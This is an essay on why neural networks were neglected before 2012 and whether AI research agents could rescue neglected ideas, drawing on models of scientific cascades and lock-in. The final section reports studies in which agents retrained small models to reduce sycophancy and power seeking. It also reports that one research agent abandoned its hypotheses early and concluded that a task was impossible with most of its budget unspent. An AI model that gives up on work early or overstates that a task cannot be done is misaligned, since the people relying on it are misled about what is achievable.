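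Later experiments gave different results on how much pretraining helped. Nair and Hinton found that it lowered the error rate of their two-layer rectified network from 17.6% to 15.2%. Glorot and colleagues used the same design on pictures of the same toys and got 16.4% without pretraining and 16.5% with it. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016), which LeCun's group wrote in late 2011 but which went unpublished for more than four years, reports that pretraining seemed to add little once the non-linearities were right. *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* reports that very deep rectified networks learned to recognise speech from random starting weights and made fewer errors than networks with S-shaped units.

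Pretraining still helped when labels were limited. On undistorted digits, a pretrained network with dropout averaged 79 errors, compared with about 110 for dropout alone. But AlexNet did not use pretraining, so researchers could have built it even if no one had thought of the technique.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

In 2010 Schmidhuber's laboratory tested whether digit recognition needed any of these techniques. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained ordinary networks with two to nine hidden layers by the standard method, using tanh units and no convolutions, pretraining, dropout or momentum. They distorted all 60,000 training digits afresh before every pass, so the networks rarely received the same image twice.

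Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous records were 39 and 40, so the lead could be due to chance. Simard's ordinary network is a more informative comparison. It had one hidden layer of 800 units and also trained on elastic distortions, but it made 70 errors, twice as many. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports that several such networks working together beat all earlier published methods, including those with pretraining.

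Cireşan and colleagues asked why there was no literature on training really big plain networks. Their answer was partly that deep networks hadn't seemed to work better than shallow ones, and partly that training took too long. Their best network took 114.5 hours to train on a graphics card. It would have taken more than six months on their ordinary processor, which was about 40 times slower. The smallest network, which had two hidden layers and made only 49 errors, would have taken about six weeks on that processor. They estimate that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on these digits, so even the smallest would have taken over two years then.

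So networks could learn to recognize digits without rectified units, dropout or pretraining. It is less clear whether they needed well-chosen starting weights. Cireşan and colleagues drew theirs from between −0.05 and 0.05 in every layer, whatever its size. By luck or by experience, they had come close to the ±0.055 that Glorot and Bengio's formula gives for layers of 1,000 units, even though ignoring layer size sounds like the carelessness Hinton had in mind.

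The result doesn't show that AlexNet could have succeeded without dropout. Distorted copies can replace new examples of digits, but they help much less with photographs. When there were no more new examples, dropout partly made up for the lack of data.

### Could anyone have noticed?

Fast computers became necessary at different times for different techniques. The table gives my rough estimates for one run of an experiment that showed each technique's value. The older processor is the 200 MHz one used to train LeNet-5.

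| Technique | Experiment | Operations | 200 MHz processor, 1990s | Pentium 4, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified units | One hidden layer, cluttered toys | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 19 months | 7 days |
| Larger starting weights | Five hidden layers, artificial shapes | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4 years | 19 days |
| Dropout | Two hidden layers, digits | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 years | 17 days |
| Pretraining | Hinton's 2006 network, digits | 8 × 10¹³ | 11 weeks | 1 day |

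I assumed 50 passes through the data for rectified units, and 50 each for pretraining and the backpropagation that follows it. The dropout experiment used 3,000 passes, though a shorter run might have shown part of the benefit. A comparison takes at least two runs, and a search takes many more. Even so, these discoveries were barely feasible on ordinary computers in the mid-1990s and required fairly little computing time by 2003.

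A supporter of the fashion view can point out that simple ideas that computers of the time could handle then took another six to nine years to appear, presumably because so few people were looking. Once pretraining had revived interest in 2006, rectified units, better starting weights and dropout all followed within six years. But graphics chips became convenient to program in 2007, so the effect of renewed interest is hard to separate from that of better computers. The papers also came mostly from laboratories in Toronto, Montreal and New York that had worked on neural networks all along. Those laboratories now had better computers and a new puzzle, which was why ordinary training did so much worse than pretraining. Glorot and Bengio set out to understand this.

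Those who hold the hardware view reply that extra researchers would have tried these techniques on small digit-recognition networks, seen little or no benefit and moved on. Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 network gives this some support. Dropout and rectified units together lowered its errors from 43 to 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Extra researchers still help when a technique's benefit is hard to see. Suppose each laboratory has a 3% chance per year of trying the right idea. Five laboratories would take about seven years on average to try it, and fifty would take 15 months. If only one in five laboratories that tried it noticed the benefit, five laboratories would take 34 years and fifty would take about four. Adding laboratories therefore saves more time when the benefit is hard to see, unless the chance of noticing it is practically zero. But this assumes that laboratories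 choose their experiments independently. If all of them believed that a hidden unit's output must follow a smooth curve, fifty might do little better than five.

I think the case that neglect delayed deep learning is strongest for rectified units. From 2004, a researcher with a desktop computer could have discovered their value in a week by training a network with a single hidden layer on NORB, a dataset of toy images. LeCun's group, which had made the dataset, published the finding only in 2009. If more people had been working on those images, someone would probably have found it several years earlier.

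Dropout is almost as good an example. Its benefit was visible on the most familiar dataset in the field, and AlexNet's forerunner beat hand-designed features only with dropout. But dropout is a stranger idea than a rectified unit, and researchers limited to small networks had less overfitting to reduce. I expect a larger field would have found it some years earlier, but not in the early 1990s.

Extra researchers would have gained less from better starting weights. Few of them would have noticed the fault in the existing weights before they had another reason to train deep networks, and those who did could have corrected it by trial and error. Pretraining might also have come a little sooner, but it mainly helped by persuading people that deep networks were worth training, and a larger, more confident field would have needed less persuading.

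## Models of how scientists come to abandon a good method

Economists and philosophers have modelled several ways that laboratories can come to share a mistaken belief even if everyone reasons well. Researchers may copy one another's choices, invest too much in one method to leave it, compete for the same credit, or hear the same bad news at the same time. A good method would come back more easily in some of these cases than in others, so the return of neural networks after 2012 is a partial test of the models.

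### Copying sensible people

An information cascade begins when it makes sense for a person to copy earlier choices whatever her own evidence suggests. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model. Suppose researchers choose one after another between neural networks and SVMs. Networks are better, but at the start nobody has reason to favour either. Each researcher runs a private experiment that points to the better method 60% of the time. She can see what earlier researchers chose but not what their experiments showed. If her evidence is evenly balanced, she tosses a coin.

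The first researcher follows her experiment, so she chooses networks with probability 0.6. If she does, the second researcher also chooses them when his own experiment favors them. When it favors SVMs, the two experiments cancel out and he tosses a coin. He therefore follows her with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If she chooses SVMs, he follows her with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

| First two choices | Calculation | Probability |
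|---|---|---|
| Both networks | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Both SVMs | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.28 |
| One of each | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.24 |

Suppose the first two researchers chose SVMs, and the third researcher's experiment favours networks. As far as she knows, the odds that two matching choices are right are 48 to 28. Her own experiment multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.6, which leaves 32 to 28. She still gives SVMs a 53% chance of being the better method, so she chooses them. She would have chosen them whatever her experiment showed, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. Everyone after that chooses SVMs too.

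If the first two researchers disagree, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. The probability W of a wrong cascade is therefore

W = 0.28 + 0.24W, so W = 0.28/0.76 ≈ 0.37.

In this model, the whole field settles on the worse method more than a third of the time, even though no one makes a mistake. A researcher who trusted only her own experiment would be wrong 40% of the time, so copying a thousand people is barely better than ignoring them. If she could see the results of the first hundred experiments and went with the majority, she would be wrong only about 2% of the time. If each experiment were right 75% of the time instead of 60%, the field would still settle on the worse method in 19% of cases.

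This gets worse when the first researcher is slightly better informed. If her experiment is a little more reliable than everyone else's, the second researcher copies her even when his own result contradicts hers, and the whole field ends up relying on a single experiment. Bell Laboratories was in roughly the first researcher's position in the mid-1990s, when some of its researchers turned to SVMs. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that they had better evidence. But LeCun's group at the same laboratory was still building check readers with neural networks, so anyone who looked closely would have seen that the leaders disagreed.

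Bikhchandani and colleagues also apply their model to journals. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper should be more inclined to reject it, and a third referee who learns of two rejections even more so. Only rejections can build up, because the first acceptance ends the process. This probably mattered little at machine learning conferences, where referees usually couldn't know about earlier rejections. But students choosing a thesis topic could easily see what others were working on.

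### Evidence that stayed private

The biggest difference between the model and science is that scientists publish their evidence. If everyone can see the experiments as well as the choices, enough results in favour of networks will change people's minds. A cascade towards SVMs could have lasted only if much of the evidence had stayed private.

Much of what researchers learned about neural networks probably went unpublished. A student who spent three months failing to train a network and then got a support vector machine (SVM) working in a week would publish the SVM result, and readers wouldn't know about the three months. Nor would they see a promising network result that a researcher dropped because nobody else seemed interested.

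But publishing the failures might have made things worse. If only about five laboratories knew how to train networks, private experiments would usually have pointed the wrong way. If each experiment was right 45% of the time but everyone thought it was right 60% of the time, a wrong cascade would form 57% of the time. With the same experiments, a field that pooled a hundred results and followed the majority would be wrong about 84% of the time. Copying does less harm than pooling here because it relies on fewer bad experiments. In that case the field's problem was that too few researchers knew how to train networks, and sharing more results would have spread the wrong conclusion.

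Cascades also break easily. In the example, suppose that after two or more choices of SVMs, someone publishes a result in favour of networks that everyone knows is only 55% reliable. For a researcher whose own experiment favours networks, the odds that SVMs are better fall from 32:28 to about 26:28, so she now chooses networks. She would do so however many people had chosen SVMs after the first two, because they were only copying. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' calculations for experiments that are right 75% of the time, an average of one such public result per 1,000 researchers raises the chance of ending up with the better method from 81% to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

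This is a serious problem for the claim that the SVM years were a cascade. Simard's digit record in 2003, the NORB results in 2004 and DanNet's wins in 2011 were all public and all better evidence than a 55% hint, so any of them should have sent people back to their own experiments. A defender of the claim can reply that a result is public in the model's sense only if everyone hears of it and knows how to interpret it. NORB, for example, was a new test from the laboratory whose method did best on it. Wilson, in the interviews by Goldblum and colleagues, says it took striking results on a benchmark that the community "broadly understood" to change people's minds.

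### Increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models choices between technologies that become more valuable as more people use them. Suppose an SVM is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every user, while a neural network starts at 4 and gains 3. The first researcher compares 10 with 4 and chooses the SVM. The second compares 11 with 4 and does the same. Nobody chooses the network, so it stays at 4, although with twenty users it would be worth 64, compared with 30 for an SVM with as many users.

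Unlike the people in a cascade, these researchers may know all of this, but each is still better off choosing the SVM. The first four users of the network would get 4, 7, 10 and 13, a total of 34, while the first four users of the SVM get 46. After that the network stays ahead, so somebody only has to make up the difference of 12, which a funder could do but a graduate student can't.

In another version of Arthur's model, researchers have different tastes. Suppose half work on images and value a network at 10 and an SVM at 6, while the other half care about theory and value them the other way round. Each earlier user of a method adds 0.5 to its value. At first everyone follows her own taste, and the lead goes back and forth depending on who happens to arrive. But once one method is nine users ahead, its lead is worth 4.5, which outweighs the difference of 4 in taste, so everyone chooses it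 from then on. This happens after 81 arrivals on average, and each method is equally likely to win.

Machine learning had several sources of increasing returns. Each new SVM user gave people more reason to improve shared SVM software, while shared code for convolutional networks remained scarce. Teaching had a similar effect, because students most easily learn what their supervisors can already do, and few supervisors could train a network. As more referees used SVMs, more of them could judge SVM papers and fewer could judge papers on networks.

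Tests can have the same effect. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) point out that a method with a good reputation attracts follow-up work and tuning, which improve its results and therefore its reputation. They ask how much the same effort would have achieved with another method. They also show that the choice of tasks can change which model ranks first. They ranked 55 language models, which others had scored on eight tasks, on every possible set of four. The 70 sets produced six different winners. If vision researchers chose data sets on which their current methods gave informative results, those data sets would tend to suit SVMs with hand-designed features, even if nobody intended it. Speech groups' long investment in mixture models is a clearer case of increasing returns.

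Unlike a cascade, lock-in gets stronger with every user. A small public result should not weaken it, so lock-in fits the weak response to NORB better than a cascade does. But a field that is deeply locked in should also change slowly once a better method appears, because people have to write new software, learn new skills and find new referees. Vision researchers switched within about a year of AlexNet, if Hinton remembers correctly.

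One explanation is that programmable graphics chips and ImageNet had made switching to neural networks easier. A vision group that wanted to switch in 2004 would have had to find its own substitutes for both. Lock-in could therefore have been fairly strong in 2004 and weak by 2012, because other people had by then done most of the work that switching required.

### Credit for the unpopular method

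The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, described how the desire for credit can keep scientists from abandoning a method. A community usually does best if some people work on the less promising method, in case the favourite fails. If scientists cared only about backing the method most likely to succeed, they would all choose the favourite. But some who want credit may choose the less popular method, because they would share any success with fewer people.

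Suppose twelve laboratories want to make computers recognise objects. SVMs succeed with probability 0.6 × n/(n + 2) if n laboratories work on them, and neural networks succeed with probability 0.3 × m/(m + 2) if m laboratories do. The chance that at least one method succeeds is 51% if all twelve laboratories work on SVMs, and 58% if eight work on SVMs and four on networks.

Now suppose that the laboratories behind a successful method share the credit equally. With all twelve on SVMs, each can expect 0.6/14, or about 0.04 of a prize. The first to switch to networks can expect 0.3/3, or 0.1. Laboratories keep switching until nine are on SVMs and three on networks. This division of labour, which results from each laboratory seeking credit for itself, is almost the best possible, and the chance of success is again about 58%.

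Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first brings the division of effort among scientists closer to what society needs. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, and a system that rewarded both discoverers would draw too many people to the weaker method.

On this account, SVM researchers shouldn't have driven out networks completely, and they didn't, but too few people may have stayed. Suppose 200 laboratories could have worked on object recognition and only five worked on networks, which is how many Cardon and colleagues' interviewee thought could train them. In the example, laboratories seeking credit would stay divided this way only if networks had about a 2% chance of success with unlimited effort, compared with 60% for SVMs. By 2000 the two methods had done about equally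 well on digits, so 2% would have been very hard to defend. The 200 is invented, and the 2% depends on the formula, but even a tenfold error would leave networks at 20%, which is not negligible.

Credit may have failed to attract more people to neural networks because the largest rewards came too late. A doctoral student who started in 2000 needed conference papers by about 2005, and whether those were accepted depended on what referees thought of neural networks at the time. Kitcher's mechanism works when people compete for the eventual reward, but much less well when they have to win a smaller one every year to stay in the field.

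### Hearing the same bad news

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how communication among scientists affects their choice of method. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) models scientists who use whichever method currently looks better to them and update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. In the model, scientists connected in a ring, each in contact with only two others, settle on the better method more often than scientists who all hear from one another, though they take longer.

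A simplified version shows why. Suppose everyone knows that SVMs succeed half the time. Networks succeed 60% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. Ten laboratories each try a network once, and each gives up on networks if fewer than half of the results it hears about are successes. If they all hear about all ten results, there is a 17% chance of four successes or fewer. In that case they all give up, and no later result can correct the mistake because nobody is using networks any more. In a ring, each laboratory hears about only three results, its own and its two neighbours'. Each laboratory is then more likely to give up (35%), but the chance that all ten do is only about 1%. Those that carry on can later convince the others.

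Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, when there are few scientists, each collects little data and the methods are hard to tell apart. The simplified version gives a similar result. If each of the ten laboratories tries a network 20 times, the chance that fewer than half of the 200 results are successes falls to about 0.2%. Scientists are then so unlikely to abandon networks by mistake that limiting communication does little except slow them down.

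The SVM years may fall within that narrow range. Few laboratories trained convolutional networks, each run took days, and on digits the best networks and the best SVMs differed by a few errors in a thousand. Some of the people who kept working on networks were also fairly isolated from mainstream machine learning. Engineers at document-reading companies judged networks by how well they worked in their companies' products, and the CIFAR programme gave a small group a reason to talk mainly to one another.

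But Hinton and LeCun attended the same conferences and read the same reviews as everyone else, so they heard the bad news about neural networks. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that stubbornness can have the same effect as isolation, because people with strong initial beliefs keep testing a method after others would have stopped. Stubbornness describes Hinton better than isolation does. A community may therefore benefit from members who are more confident than their evidence justifies, provided that they don't all believe the same thing.

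### What happens to real scientists

All of these models leave out power. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, while outsiders published about 8% more, drew on different earlier work, and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers. The outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. It is unclear whether something similar happened with SVMs, because neural networks returned while the leading SVM researchers were alive and working.

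Crowding may also protect established ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and new papers were less likely to become famous. Chu and Evans argue that readers with too much to read fall back on well-known work. This explanation fits machine learning today better than in 2004, when a determined researcher could look through every paper at NIPS.

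Bao, Lu and Li (2026) studied deep learning directly in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, using 5,359 people who had published at NIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012. They tracked these researchers' papers at the two conferences until 2022. For each year, a language model compared the text of a researcher's new papers with that of her earlier ones and scored their similarity from 0 to 100, a measure they call persistence. They then estimated how persistence was related to output and citations, controlling for fixed differences between people and between years, and for the researcher's co-authors.

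After AlexNet, a researcher whose work was ten points more similar to her earlier work published about 0.28 more papers a year, but her papers ranked 1.8 percentile points lower in citations among papers from the same conference and year. Prolific authors and people in large, long-standing teams changed direction less than others.

This effect is small and depends somewhat on the method. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers who had similar records before 2013, the more persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year on average, but the difference in citations was only about one percentile point and could easily have been due to chance. About a fifth of the original effect came from the declining popularity of persistent researchers' topics. Skill may explain some of the rest, since the researchers who moved furthest may have been the best prepared for deep learning.

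The citation penalty for staying with an old subject was almost zero from 2013 to 2015, then grew until 2022. People who stayed therefore had little immediate reason to stop, and they went on publishing more than those who changed. This looks like Arthur's increasing returns within one career, where existing skills, code and co-authors keep producing papers. A field can still change quickly through newcomers and a few converts, even if many of its members stay with their old subjects. Since the study starts in 2003, it can't show whether people left neural networks in the 1990s for similar reasons.

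### Benchmarks, for and against networks

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) gives a history of AI in which shared tests have both good and bad effects. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including former managers at DARPA (formerly ARPA), and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018.

According to Koch and Peterson, AI had no agreed way of telling whether anything worked until the 1980s. Rival schools each had their own leader and toy problems. DARPA gave large grants to a few universities, and its managers often lacked the knowledge to judge the results. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, the managers went by the speakers' "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness", and by how other grant holders in the audience reacted. These conditions favor a cascade, because people who can't assess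 the evidence have to go by what others do.

After funding collapsed in the late 1980s, DARPA began to pay for work on defined tasks and measured success by accuracy on a shared data set. Newcomers no longer had to win over the leader of a school of thought. Koch and Peterson argue that this led to rapid progress and later allowed deep learning to take over, because no other method gained as much accuracy from more data and faster computers. They call the resulting dominance of one method a monoculture.

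Their benchmarking era runs from 1987 to 2011, almost exactly the years of the lag. Researchers turned away from neural networks while the field was becoming more objective, which is evidence against blaming the neglect on prejudice alone. It also shows a limit of benchmarks, which compare methods only on the data people have. The reception of LeCun's scene-parsing paper suggests that even a good score didn't always persuade other researchers.

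AlexNet started a shift back to neural networks. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) says that from around 2015 deep learning marginalised other methods in vision and language research, including kernel methods and boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) summarises Koch and Peterson as finding that SVMs, boosting and Bayesian methods faded after about 2014, partly because benchmarks were so narrow. If displacing rivals is enough to make the SVM's earlier rise a fashion, then deep learning's rise was a fashion too.

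Referees may still be filtering out unusual ideas. In *Position*, an opinion paper at ICML, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) complains that a good idea can fail if it has neither a strong theorem nor large benchmark results. SVM researchers had the theorems in 1998 and large companies have the benchmark results now, so someone with a promising method but neither of these would have had trouble in both periods.

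### A cascade or a justified consensus?

The speed of the change after 2012 counts against deep lock-in, but it doesn't prove there was a cascade. Researchers who had good reasons to prefer SVMs would also have switched when AlexNet won so clearly. The explanations differ in their other predictions.

| | Cascade | Deep lock-in | Justified consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' private results before 2012 | Often favour networks, but people ignore them | May favour networks, but switching costs too much | Mostly favour SVMs |
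| After a modest public success for networks | Many people try them again | Almost nobody switches | A few people switch, where the result is relevant |
| After a large public success | Rapid change | Slow change | Rapid change |

The public response to neural networks fits a justified consensus at least as well as a cascade, since the modest successes of 2003 and 2004 attracted few people and the large one of 2012 attracted nearly everyone. But sensible vision researchers should have paid some attention to NORB, and the weak response to it suggests that researchers had stopped following work on networks or found them too much trouble to try.

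Researchers' private results would be the best evidence. In a cascade, by definition, people's choices don't depend on their own evidence. Comparisons from old theses, laboratory notebooks and rejected submissions between 1995 and 2011 could show whether people who got good results from networks were more likely to continue with them. If they gave up as often as people who got bad results, that would suggest a cascade or lock-in. Their emails and grant applications might show which, since a person in a cascade thinks networks are worse, while a person who is locked in may think they are better but too hard to adopt. Asking people today would be much less reliable, because everyone now knows which method won.

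Comparing separate communities would also help show whether researchers copied one another. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite tonsil removal, which in the late 1960s and 1970s was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. Children's medical needs presumably didn't differ that much, so doctors were probably following local custom. If groups that worked on the same images but rarely met had chosen different methods, and each group had been nearly unanimous, copying within groups would be a likely explanation. The split between document engineers and vision researchers is weak evidence of copying, because they had different problems.

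Even a complete reversal can be hard to interpret. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that in one New Mexico village, the share of farmers growing a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%. They suggest that this may have been a mistaken cascade that corrected itself, but the villagers said they gave up the corn because they had tried it and it tasted worse.

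## Whether automated AI researchers would rescue neglected ideas

Few people worked on neural networks in 2000, partly because students who chose them risked their careers. An AI system that does research has no career to risk, and a company can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. If good ideas are neglected because too few researchers are willing to work on them, such systems might rescue them. But AI systems learn from what people have published, so they might instead repeat a field's habits on a much larger scale.

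### What AI systems did in 2026

The companies that build these systems say the systems already speed up research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite OpenAI's claim in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. They add that OpenAI's 81-page technical description doesn't mention this help.

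In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give much more detail about a project at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They set teams of five Claude agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search the web and run programs. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain the small model, ran it for about half an hour on one graphics chip, and shared the score with the other four. The teams worked for up to two days each and produced 1,601 methods in all.

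For seven of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy results.

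Those agents always had a score to raise, but Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling a language model's personality traits and the other about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. A Claude agent had six days, $3,000 in model fees and rented graphics chips to write a paper on each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's versions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

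The agents did all the programming, repaired crashing machines, and began with much the same hypotheses as the human authors, but they gave up on those hypotheses too easily. In the study of tables, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly by testing them on artificially altered data. It had 110 hours left, but it never tried a fundamentally different approach and wrote a paper arguing that the task couldn't be done. It finished with 59% of its budget for model fees unspent. A student who trained a small network in 1998, got a poor result and went back to SVMs made a similar mistake, but hers was more excusable because she couldn't have afforded a larger test.

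This evidence comes from only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. The researchers who ran the test also point out that some of them were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A second attempt at the study of tables using GPT-5.6 Sol failed in mostly the same ways, although that agent ran out of money instead of leaving it unspent. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test.

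### The case for rescue

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. At that rate, the $10 million that CIFAR spent on its neural network programme would pay for one agent to work around the clock for about 285 years. The graphics chips would cost extra, but a funder would no longer have to persuade anyone to spend ten years on an unfashionable subject.

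Copies of an AI system can also test unpromising methods without putting a career at risk. A doctoral student who spends three years on a method that never works may have to leave research. If a hundred copies each spend a month on a hundred hopeless methods, their owner loses some money but learns which methods failed under which conditions. Researchers have mostly kept such failures private, which helps cascades persist, so a published record of them would be useful even if none of the copies found a method that worked.

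Agents could search old papers for ideas that hardly anyone followed up. Rectified units were one such idea for more than ten years. Fishman and Hancox-Li mention a similar small change that people could test today. A real neuron applies a nonlinear function to each input before adding the inputs up, as well as to the total. Copying this often takes one line of code, but it isn't widely used. The change may well be useless, but an agent could test it without first being convinced that it would work. At half an hour per test, an agent could try about 17,500 such changes a year on one graphics chip.

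Agents may also be easier than people to steer away from fashionable methods. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted a method only if a language model rated it sufficiently novel. For sycophancy, this raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. The more novel methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the scores the agents were trying to raise. On a separate test the agents had not optimised for, the novel method was much better for one behaviour and worse for the other.

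### 4,000 ideas, 200 of them different

Copies of one model might all overlook the same things. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language model wrote 4,000 short research ideas on each topic. The researchers converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted it as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates, and new ones had almost stopped appearing by the end.

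The counting method could explain part of this. An idea counts as new only if it differs from every earlier one, so even rare false matches add up. If one in a thousand pairs of distinct ideas scored above 0.8, and these matches were independent, the last idea would have a 98% chance of matching at least one of the 3,999 before it. Nobody asked people for 4,000 ideas on the same topic, so we don't know when they would have started to repeat themselves.

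The same difficulty affects a larger debate about whether different models think alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, and answers from different models were almost as similar. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports similar results for 23 models in 13 languages.

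Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two answers to the same request look similar on this measure. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Other answers compared it to pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Changing the request made the answers more varied. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

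Writing metaphors is also very different from doing research. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared 219,655 research ideas from AI systems with papers by humans in 155 areas of science. They gave each system five related papers to start from and told it to be original.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
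| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers. The difference was modest, but it appeared in every field except mathematics. Using several models increases the spread only a little, since the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570. The second row probably exaggerates the difference, because its human papers are those that cite a starting paper, and people often cite papers on quite different subjects. Four of the five models were also fairly small. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was much larger, but its ideas were the least spread out.

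Some results suggest greater variety. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), based on ratings by 6,749 scientists, reports that models trained to reason at length proposed a wider range of hypotheses than ordinary chat models. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes eight runs of one model on the same programming task, all starting from the same state. The runs got stuck for long periods at very different scores, and each produced variations on its own kind of solution.

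If each copy of a model has a 1% chance of trying a neglected idea, 500 copies are 99% likely to include at least one that does. But if the chance is zero because the model rates the idea as absurd, even a million copies won't help. The average similarity between copies can't distinguish these cases, because an idea that one copy in a hundred proposes hardly affects the average.

### Learning the field's taste

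On most of the behaviours that Chen and colleagues studied, the agents kept to one kind of method. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, an approach that builds on one earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues think that the agents got these preferences from the dominant literature. But on two other behaviours, the agents switched methods about halfway through, when a different one began to score higher. An SVM researcher who switched to neural networks after seeing the NORB results in 2004 would have done so before most of her field.

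It is unclear whether a narrow search does any harm. Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely a team searched and how much its score improved. Two papers that use FML-bench, a set of machine learning tasks, reach opposite conclusions. *FML-bench* (2025) reports that broad exploration helps agents, while *FML-bench* (2026) reports that the better agents settled early on one direction and that the variety of their solutions made no difference. All these scores measure progress within a single run, so they could miss harm that appears later. A researcher who settled on SVMs in 1995 would also have scored well for several years, before neural networks overtook them.

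Automated reviewers may add to the conformity. They could decide which of a million machine-written proposals get any computing time, and they would have learned from past papers and reviews what a good proposal looks like. *Thousands of scientists* reports that scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own and cared more about whether a hypothesis was probably true than whether it was new. A model trained on their ratings would presumably learn the same preferences. According to earlier research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), reviews written by language models focus on technical soundness and discuss novelty less than expert reviews do.

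So far, automated judges are too inaccurate to apply any taste reliably. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, the best one distinguished highly rated ideas from poorly rated ones 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though human reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time. Judges like these give a neglected idea nearly the same chance as a popular one, which is wasteful but better than being prejudiced against it.

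*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents follow a field. It gave agents the papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared the proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. The agents chose many of the same problems as people but rarely the same approaches, and making the group of agents up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap.

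If this result is right, the agents were not simply copying fashionable ideas, though they don't seem to have found many good neglected ones either. Experts who reviewed a sample without knowing who had written each proposal gave the lowest marks to those that resembled no human paper. But the experts belong to the field whose judgment is in question. A panel of vision researchers in 2003 would probably also have given poor marks to a proposal for a 60-million-weight convolutional network.

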